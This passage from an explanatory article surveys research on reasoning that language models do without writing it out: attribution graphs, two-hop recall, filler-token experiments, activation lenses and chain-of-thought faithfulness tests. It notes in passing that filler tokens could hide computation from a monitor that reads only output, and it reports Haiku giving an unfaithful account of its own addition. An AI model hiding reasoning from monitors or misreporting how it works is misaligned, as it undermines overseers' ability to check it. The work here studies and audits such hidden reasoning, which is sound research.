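An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the activity of some features in that model and checking whether other features and the output change as predicted. According to Neuronpedia, an interpretability research platform, groups at Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and elsewhere have since replicated and extended the work. Anthropic has also used its published tools to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

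### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes naming a capital city. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to the answer that skips the Texas features.

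The researchers tested this by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

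The most direct evidence for the middle step came from swapping one state's features for another's. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced that answer.

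The swap also worked with places that aren't US states, though some required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places may fit less naturally into this circuit.

This is good evidence that Haiku can carry out two dependent lookups before writing anything. It doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the shortcut, or how often the model uses the longer route on other questions.

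### Adding two numbers along parallel paths

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by working on several partial answers at once. One path estimates the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a result near 92. Another uses features that work like a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision. Later features combine these partial answers into 95. Children, by contrast, learn to add the ones column first and carry the 1, so they can't finish the tens column until they have the carry.

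Ameisen and colleagues checked that the paths were separate. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. That answer has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 in 59 had also replaced the missing 6. But the same reasoning predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, and the model gave 91, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the approximate-size features affected the estimate but not the last-digit path.

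The model uses the same table in problems that don't look like addition. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a list of astronomical observations. Earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45. The feature also helped predict the year of a journal article from its volume number, 36, and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

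A model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the output towards 9, but other features indicated that the expression had another step, and the model multiplied the 9 by 3.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation wasn't faithful, because the graph for its answer showed the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain addition from human explanations in its training data, but learns to add through a different process.

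These parallel paths suit a network with limited depth because no path has to wait for a carry. They also show that a calculation with many written steps doesn't necessarily require as many steps, one after another, inside the network.

### When the bridge comes too late

Two lookups can't be done side by side if the second needs the result of the first. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) studied where each lookup happens in six open models with 32 to 80 layers. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, an online database of facts. To remove shortcuts, they discarded any question the model could still answer when part of the question was missing. For example, they would drop the Imagine question if "The spouse of Imagine is" also produced "Yoko Ono".

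They then took the vector at the last token of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" and inserted it into an unrelated prompt that led the model to describe whatever the vector represented. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the bridge as found. This method, Patchscopes, can identify entities whose names take several tokens, which the logit lens can't. It found the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, nearly always in early layers. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered the full question correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the prompt.

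Biran and colleagues think that when the bridge appears too late, the remaining layers don't contain the knowledge needed for the second lookup. Copying a late vector back into an earlier layer corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position.

For the upper figure, the researchers tried many combinations of source and target layers and counted a success if any of them gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some of the corrections could be luck. The difference in timing also varied between models, with the bridge appearing later in wrong answers in four of the six and slightly earlier in the other two.

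Other work suggests that timing is only part of the problem. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that higher layers often fail to use a bridge that the model has correctly retrieved. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which the bridge's representation became so strong that it drowned out the final answer, an error much like the "Denmark" mistake.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models work through the hops in layer order. Biran and colleagues' own averages leave some room for doubt, because at the last token of the prompt, the final answer became readable before the bridge in three of the six models, including both versions of LLaMA 3. But the bridge had usually appeared earlier at the end of the song's title, and the averages cover different sets of questions, so this order doesn't rule out a step-by-step process.

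### Facts learned separately

Shortcuts are hard to filter out because nobody can check all of a model's training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing 693 chains of facts about fictional people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on these facts, with 30 wordings of each question and answer.

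For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. This gave the models a chance to learn how to combine two facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts, and the researchers tested them on the two-hop question.

The models could recall the individual facts, and they answered most of the new questions correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance. In the two open models, where the researchers could measure the probability of any answer, the correct city was about as likely as a city picked at random from the other answers.

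A late bridge can't explain this complete failure. If the model stores facts at random depths, the first fact should be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues still tried to force the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy stayed near chance. They also trained layer 10 to represent the bridge directly. The model learned to do this for the questions in its training data, but not for new ones.

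A theorem in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) is consistent with this. In the setting it covers, a model that learns A → B and B → C separately does not learn to go straight from A to C. It may do so if both steps appear in one training sequence. Balesni and colleagues also saw some success when they put the two facts in the same training document. But such training can link Russ directly to Showing, so success there is weaker evidence that the model silently works out the intermediate step. Llama 3 8B also had some success without fine-tuning when both facts were in the prompt, among ten unrelated chains.

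The clearest success came when a model combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. They used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each. The model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and answered about 65% of the questions about the real ones. Without written steps, it got about 20% of the combined questions right. No text could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the facts itself. But if it had done so whenever it knew both facts, it would have scored around 64%.

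Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge plays two incompatible roles. When the model learns "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to represent Hay as a word to output, but to find Hay's birthplace, it needs Hay as an input. Writing the name solves this, because the token goes back in through the embedding table. They present this as speculation, and they don't explain why the model does so much better when one of the two facts is real.

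Fine-tuning may also be a poor guide to what models learn in pre-training, which provides far more text and far more varied uses of each fact. Pan and colleagues report that the training data needed for silent reasoning grows exponentially with the number of hops, although much less is needed if the difficulty increases gradually. Balesni and colleagues found that leading models still did better on questions about real facts with written steps, but that the gap might be shrinking as models get larger. They caution that larger models could have memorised more of the answers.

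### Silent arithmetic in a newer model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. They then looked for signs of the calculation in the model's activations at the copied words.

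Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a refinement of the logit lens, which often gives meaningless results in earlier layers. The new lens measures how a small change in the vector at layer ℓ affects the last layer, L:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, ℓ)

The average covers a thousand prompts, all positions i in them, and every position j at or after i. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and applying the unembedding ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model output, at its own position or a later one.

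At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens's top words in earlier layers included "arithmetic" and "math". The intermediate result, "nine", came next, followed in higher layers by the final result, "seven". Both appeared at this one position, and neither was in the text. In the last layers, the lens showed only "edly", the next piece of the word the model was copying.

In a larger set of trials, the results of such calculations almost never appeared unless the prompt asked for them. When it did, they appeared in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. The criterion was lenient, since a trial counted if the right answer ranked first at any layer above any copied token. But this can't account for the whole effect, because trials almost never met the same criterion when the prompt didn't ask for the results.

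A readout shows that the numbers are present, but not that the model uses them. Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the representations that their lens can read. The model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests that models use such representations to work things out, as Haiku used Texas. However, the lens can easily miss a step that the model doesn't write down, because it only recognises concepts that fit in one token, and the representations it can read never made up more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

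### How much human work fits into an immediate answer?

Redwood Research has estimated how hard a competition mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, which tests of facts and small sums don't show. It used a time horizon, which is how long people take on problems that the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Redwood found that the horizon had been doubling about every nine months.

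A language model estimated the human times, since Redwood didn't time people solving the problems. If every estimate is double the real time, the true horizon is 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time is still nine months. If the error is larger for harder problems, the doubling time is wrong too.

Even if the human times were accurate, we couldn't infer from 3.5 minutes how many dependent steps the network performed. A person may spend much of that time writing down sums one after another, while a model can do many in parallel or recognise a pattern and skip most of them. Extra tokens in the prompt can also raise some models' scores, even when they add no information.

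If the trend continued, the best models of late summer 2026 would have a horizon of about 7 minutes. Later evidence on silent reasoning is difficult to compare with this estimate. For example, MBaert's test of Astra counted how many arithmetic updates the model could follow with reasoning switched off, which doesn't translate into minutes of competition mathematics.

Memorised shortcuts can inflate these scores, just as they do for two-hop questions. Competition problems circulate online with their solutions, so a model may have memorised a problem's answer or a close variant. It then gets credit for solving a problem that takes a person several minutes, even though it only recalled the solution. Using problems written after the model's training data ends, or changing the numbers in old ones, reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a new problem may still be solvable with a trick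 that is common in the training data.

Hidden reasoning is a separate risk with commercial models. Outsiders usually reach these through an API, which returns the model's output from the developer's servers. Developers often withhold a reasoning model's chain of thought, so an answer that looks immediate may follow hundreds of hidden tokens. Turning reasoning off in the settings should prevent this, but outsiders have to trust that the setting works as described. Experimenters can detect long hidden reasoning from response times and the number of tokens billed, though a short burst would be harder to spot. With an open-weight model, they can run the network themselves and check that the first token it generates belongs to the answer.

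## Do extra tokens without meaning help a model to reason?

A model that must answer immediately has few token positions after the question in which to compute. Experimenters can add positions by inserting filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before the answer. Filler lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps.

If filler tokens raise accuracy, some of the benefit of an ordinary chain of thought may come from the extra token positions rather than from its content. A monitor that reads the output would also miss part of the computation, because it would see only dots.

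In 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than without them on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, according to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024). Pfau and colleagues pointed out that these results didn't show whether transformers can't benefit from filler or these models just hadn't learned to. To find out, they trained small transformers from scratch on two artificial tasks.

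### Teaching a small network to use dots

In the main task, 3SUM, the network must decide whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero. Each column of digits is added separately, and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the first digits of the last three strings add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, and the second digits add up to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Both sums end in 0, so the answer is yes.

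Pfau and colleagues trained a network with four layers and 34 million parameters. With six strings of three digits, it could learn the task with or without dots. With 12 strings, which form 220 possible triples, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them, it reached 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

The dots helped only after a particular kind of training. Half of the training examples contained dots, and the other half contained a chain of thought that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. For the four strings above, that list is 11, 74, 28, 83, 37, 90. No entry depends on any other, so the network can compute them all at once, each at its own position. The next layer can then check whether a third string brings a pair's sum to zero, as 27 does for 83.

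This supervision was dense because the network had to predict every sum, which gave it feedback at every position. After this training, the network could do the same sums in its layers at the dot positions. Networks trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14 strings, no better than without dots. The dots are the same whatever the network computes at their positions, so the only feedback came from the final yes-or-no answer.

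"Let's Think Dot by Dot" also tested a chain of thought closer to how a person might work. The model first looked for triples whose first digits added up to zero, then checked the next digit only for those. Each step depended on the result of the one before, and a row of dots can't reproduce that dependence. Eight of the nine networks trained on these examples gained nothing from dots, and the ninth barely used them.

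The second task, 2SUM-Transform, asks how many pairs in a list add up to zero. A transformer can normally do this in one pass, so the researchers shifted every digit and revealed the shifts only in the last token of the input. This kept the network from doing the sums while it read the list. The filler repeated the shifted list with dots in between. The best of five networks scored 94% with this filler, 95% with written steps that undid the shifts, and 79% with neither.

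Pfau and colleagues tested whether the dots in 3SUM held useful computation by freezing all of a trained network except its last attention layer, then retraining that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when the layer had 60% of them. This fits the intended method, since 60% of the network's 184 dots is about 110, and there were only 91 pairs.

These experiments showed that a transformer can use filler tokens, but gave little reason to expect that ordinary models do. Most human reasoning in text is step by step, and training on that kind of reasoning failed to teach the skill. Pfau and colleagues expected large models to learn it only if their training text contained enough problems whose parts can be solved in parallel, along with suitable demonstrations. Work on special "pause" tokens also suggested that training was necessary. Brauer and colleagues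 cite a 2024 study by Goyal and colleagues in which models improved on several benchmarks when pause tokens were present from pre-training onwards, but had mixed results when the tokens were introduced only in fine-tuning.

### Larger models gain without special training

Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research repeated the test on newer models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer relatively easy competition math problems immediately. Its score rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt contained filler such as "1 2 3 …", a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷).

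In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop…* (2026), he then tested questions that require chaining several facts. Filler greatly improved the scores of the most capable models, and repeating the question worked about as well. Brauer and colleagues report that filler counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

As far as outsiders know, none of these models was trained on filler, but they can't check this or inspect the activations. Brauer and colleagues therefore studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks in which they knew every intermediate value. Each prompt contained five solved examples with the same filler, then a question, the filler and the word "Answer:".

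| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

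The equations also included variables irrelevant to the question, and Kimi K2 got a slightly easier version. Choosing the best filler after seeing the results slightly exaggerates gains like these, but every length of filler helped significantly on the equations.

The counting filler changed more of DeepSeek V3's answers on two-fact additions than the small net gain reflects. It turned 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right, but accuracy rose by only about three points, so it must also have turned dozens of right answers wrong.

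Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on the one-fact task, while scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse. More filler helped up to a point, after which accuracy levelled off and then fell. Filler before the question didn't help at all. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model can't use filler positions before the question to process it.

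A third model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on the letter task and nothing on the additions, so size alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. Filler did help Kimi K2.5, which succeeded Kimi K2 and was trained in explicit reasoning. When Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning section, filler raised its score from 39% to 48% on two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations. The model could also write the filler itself. It followed the required format in 71% of attempts, and in those it scored 29% without filler, 39% with 25 dots and 46% with 25 counting tokens.

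### One addition, layer by layer

Brauer and colleagues first looked at where the answer position gets its information. In DeepSeek V3, 70% to 90% of that position's attention goes to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler. Without filler, the share that goes to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, the question's share in that layer drops to 3% or 4%, while ten dots get 13% and a hundred dots get 18%. The dots attend to the question, and later dots attend heavily to earlier ones. So with filler, information about the question reaches the answer largely through the dots, a route Brauer and colleagues call a relay.

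Attention weights don't reveal what the dots pass on. For that, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and position and looked at the integer that ranked highest. They did this for 244 two-fact additions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots. Applied to "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon", the typical pattern is as follows:

- The first number, 74, is easiest to read at the label "Filler:", just before the dots, in layer 50. At this one place, the top integer matched the first number in 79% of the questions.
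- The second number, 6, is easiest to read at one of the dots, in layer 51. The match there was 58%.
- The sum, 80, appears at the answer position in layer 59, with a match of 88%. The network's output follows almost immediately.

This sequence obeys the rule that information can only move to higher layers and later positions. The network has eight layers, from 51 to 59, to bring the two numbers together and add them, but it may have started earlier. The network may be able to use a number before the layer where it is easiest to read, and the logit lens is unreliable in lower layers. In the one-fact task, the answer position was already reading from the dots at layer 40.

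The exact dot at which a number is clearest also matters little, because the clearest position for the second number moved by four dots in a more precise copy of the model. In longer rows, each number was readable at a dozen or more positions. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed for other experiments on silent arithmetic, showed the numbers at the same three places as the logit lens.

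When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, it usually still represented both atomic numbers but not the correct sum. It had therefore usually recalled the facts and failed at the addition. The missing sum is less informative, because a model about to output a wrong number need not represent the right one in its last layers. On the letter task, however, the name of the capital was often harder to find when the answer was wrong, so the model had sometimes failed to recall it.

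### Moving filler from one question to another

Even if a number is readable, the answer might not depend on it. Brauer and colleagues tested this by copying parts of the KV cache from one run into another. Suppose one prompt asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 35 + 93 = 128, and another asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus 93, which is 74 + 93 = 167. The experimenter copies only the keys and values at the dots from the tungsten run into the Mozart run. If the answer depends on information about the fact stored at the dots, 167 should become more likely.

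The experiment used 500 pairs of one-fact questions and 100 dots. The other question's answer typically rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among all possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in only 13% of cases, or 22% when the run that supplied the dots had been right and the run that received them had been wrong.

On 409 pairs of equation problems, the transplant raised the other problem's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 35% of cases but produced the other problem's answer in only 6%. Most of the changed answers were simply wrong. Activations from another problem could disturb a calculation in many ways, so a changed answer is weak evidence by itself. It is much harder to explain why one specific number rose by more than 200 ranks unless the dots carried information about it.

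In the two-fact task, they also tested individual positions, using 50 dots and pairs of questions that differed only in the first element. Transplanting all 53 filler positions (the dots and their label) moved the other question's answer up by 70 ranks. Most of the effect came from the 12 positions where the logit lens often found the first number. Transplanting only those moved the answer up by 65 ranks, while transplanting the remaining 41 moved it up by only 12 and never produced a full swap.

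The low rate of full swaps is understandable because the answer position can still read the original question in the cache, so the dots are only one of several routes by which information can reach the answer. The transplants also don't show where the network computed the value of "cad". It could have computed the value at the line that defines "cad" and copied the result to the dots, or computed it at the dots themselves.

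### Reading the dots without knowing the question

The researchers had to know which numbers to look for to make the maps above, but they also built a method for an auditor who doesn't know this. The method applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network and subtracts each token's average probability across all questions, which removes tokens that are always present. It then sums the scores over these layers and positions and keeps the top 50 tokens. Another language model, the judge, gets this list without the question or the answer and guesses what the first model was working on.

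One such list began with the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5" a little further down. Boron's atomic number is 5 and neptunium's is 93. The list also contained "Californ", the start of californium, whose atomic number is 98, the sum of the two. Its presence may be a coincidence, since uranium was on the list too.

The table gives the share of correctly answered questions in which the true value was among the top two candidates. For questions with two facts, both true values had to be among the top two.

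| Task | Model | Without a judge | Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

When the judge received the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1%, so it wasn't just guessing likely numbers. It also used the words in the list. When Brauer and colleagues removed everything except the numbers from the DeepSeek V3 lists, Sonnet's accuracy on two facts dropped from 82% to 36%. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, Sonnet still got both right in 39% of cases, presumably because it saw the names of the elements and knew their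 atomic numbers.

Those names appear in the question, so part of the 82% may reflect which elements the question mentioned rather than what DeepSeek V3 had worked out about them. The equations are a cleaner test because their variables have nonsense names and their numbers are random. There the method found the middle value in 82% of cases without a judge, and adding the judge did not improve the result.

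All four tasks have intermediate values that fit in a word or a number, and none gave either model an incentive to hide them. An intention to deceive, for example, might not correspond to any token the logit lens could find. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so nobody outside Anthropic or Google could use it on Claude or Gemini.

### Dots compared with written steps

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. In the example from the table, the chain of values is 50, 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. They mapped where such values appeared in 500 problems under each of three conditions.

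Without filler, the whole chain appeared at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it down. In this respect, filler looks more like an immediate answer computed across more positions than a silent chain of thought. This agrees with the theory, since dots add no depth. The comparison is visual and covers a single task, and the paper doesn't claim that the two methods use different algorithms.

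The dots mostly held results rather than copies of the input. The middle value (79 in the example) was among the top five numbers in 95% of problems, and the next product was in 86%. The starting value, which the prompt states, was among them in only 22%.

Each value in the chain depends on the one before, so it is still unclear why this task gained the most. Perhaps filler tokens give the network more chances to pick out the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones, or let several positions process the same chain in parallel.

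### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) show in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that the benefit varies a great deal. They tested 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, such as ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2. Every prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler counted from 1 to 100. These are the results for the ten models in which they could reliably prevent written reasoning:

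| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
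| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | 31.5% → 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

With 1,000 problems per task, many of these scores have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so changes of two or three points may be due to chance. On arithmetic, only the three closed models clearly gained. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler can't help a model that is too weak at a task. That may explain the results for the lowest-scoring models, but DeepSeek V3.2 started from a higher score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gained nothing. A model's response to filler can also vary between tests. Kimi K2.5 gained nothing here but gained 15 points on the equations used by Brauer and colleagues.

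The choice of filler also matters. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including prime numbers, animal names, US states and random tokens. Nearly all of them helped Claude Opus 4.5 and none hurt it. Qwen3-235B was much more sensitive to the kind of filler. With ten solved examples and 100 filler tokens, 12 kinds raised its multiplication score and 5 lowered it, for an average gain of 0.8 points. With no solved examples, the ranking roughly reversed, and the kinds that had helped most now did the most harm. All 17 kinds helped Qwen3-235B on another task, counting the variables in a piece of code.

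### When a model reasons anyway

The APIs for the other three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, don't allow prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's reply. If the reply already contains the filler and "Answer:", the model has to continue with the answer. Without prefilling, it may ignore the instructions and work through the problem in words.

Baherwani and colleagues discarded replies in which a model wrote out its reasoning when asked to produce filler. Models do this more often on hard problems, so the problems that remain are easier than average. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gain in the study, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its filler replies, so the 91.7% is based on roughly a hundred of the thousand problems.

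Two tests of Claude Opus 4.5 suggest how large this distortion can be. When the model wrote its own counting filler freely, it reasoned in words 61% of the time and scored 67% on the problems where it didn't. When the researchers forced an immediate answer after the filler, it reasoned in almost no replies and scored 58%. Selecting easier problems thus added about nine points, nearly as much as the filler itself.

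The same concern applies in principle to the filler that Kimi K2.5 wrote for Brauer and colleagues, who excluded 29% of its attempts. But only 1% of all attempts contained written reasoning, and the gain was about the same when the researchers supplied the filler themselves.

### Filler that cannot read the question

Baherwani and colleagues found a gain that can't be explained in the simplest way, by the network using the extra positions to work on the question. Without solved examples, Qwen3-235B got 57.3% of the multiplications right, and 60.9% when counting filler was added. When they blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, so that those positions couldn't receive any information about the question, the score was still 60.7%. A second set of runs showed the same pattern with lower scores: 42% without filler, 47% with it and 49% with the block.

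Something other than work on the question must have produced this gain. Attention weights sum to one, so extra tokens change how much weight the answer position gives to everything else, which might happen to improve the result. Filler also increases the distance between the question and the answer. Baherwani and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues, who attributed such gains to shifts in MLP activations and reproduced them by intervening in the network while it ran.

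Filler might also act as a cue. A row of numbers could make the model more likely to answer with a number in the expected format, or to treat the question as a test. Such effects can be strong. On the researchers' own servers, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplications right with ten solved examples. Its accuracy fell to zero when names of animals or fruits came between the question and the answer. The model could still multiply, but the words made it abandon the short format and write very long replies.

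There is less evidence that filler acts as a cue for Claude Opus 4.5. Its multiplication score was almost the same whether or not the instructions mentioned the filler (80.7% and 80.8%), and filler before the question gave it almost no benefit. A general cue that a test is under way should work whether it comes before or after the question. But filler before the question, unlike filler after it, doesn't change the distance between question and answer, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of position.

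Baherwani and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen3-235B to predict the right answer from the activations at the filler tokens. They used the variable-counting task, where animal names helped much more as filler than Fibonacci numbers did. In layer 75, the probes were right 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. The activations at the more helpful filler contained more information about the answer, but the probe results don't show whether the model used it.

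They then copied the activations at the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. In layers 0 to 30, this recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, though full recovery is expected at layer 0, where patching amounts to swapping the words themselves. Recovery fell to 54% at layer 50 and disappeared by layer 70, which suggests that later positions read what they need from the filler somewhere in between.

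The best evidence that a model can use filler positions to work on the question comes from the cache transplants in DeepSeek V3, where activations from the dots of one question pushed the model's answer to another question towards one particular wrong number. A better spread of attention or a cue to the format would be the same for every question, so neither could favour that number. The transplants don't measure how much of the gain in accuracy depends on this work, and the blocked filler in Qwen3-235B shows that a gain can occur without it. The two findings come from different models and tasks, and neither team ran the other's test on its own model.

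## Does the answer change when the written reasoning is cut short or altered?

Filler experiments don't show whether a model uses the meaning of its own reasoning. To test this, experimenters have the model write an ordinary chain of thought, then cut the text short or insert an error and check whether the answer changes.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed two tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and later papers still build on them. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each.

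In one question, 30% of a population own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of the population has at least four? The model worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose the right option. The first test, early answering, then goes as follows:

1. The experimenters split the chain into sentences.
2. They delete all of it, then all but the first sentence, then all but the first two, and so on.
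3. After each cut, they ask for the most likely answer and write the start of the reply themselves, so that the model's next token has to be the letter of an option.
4. They record how often this letter matches the one the model chose after the full chain.

In the second test, another language model rewrites one sentence so that it contains a mistake. The experimenters delete everything after that sentence, and the original model continues from there and answers. In the TV question, the mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then reached 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.

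### The area over the curve

Both tests produce a curve of how often the answer stays the same against how much of the original chain is left. Lanham and colleagues summarise it with the area over the curve (AOC), the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 100%. If the answer is the same at every cut, even with no text, the area is 0. The more text the model needs before it reaches its final answer, the larger the area.

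Suppose early answering gives these results for chains of four sentences:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full chain | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Gap to 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

One way to compute the area is to draw straight lines between neighbouring points, which gives four strips, each a quarter of the chain wide. Their average heights are 55%, 40%, 20% and 5%, so the area is (0.55 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.30. For a whole benchmark, Lanham and colleagues calculate the area for each chain length and weight it by how many chains have that length.

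The area's practical maximum is below 1. A model that guessed among five options until it read the last sentence would match its final answer a fifth of the time before then, which gives an area of about 0.70 when the reasoning is four sentences long.

| Benchmark | AOC, early answering | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
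| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% → 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

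The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the last three benchmarks. The rate was lower on those three because the model could already answer most of their questions without a chain of thought.

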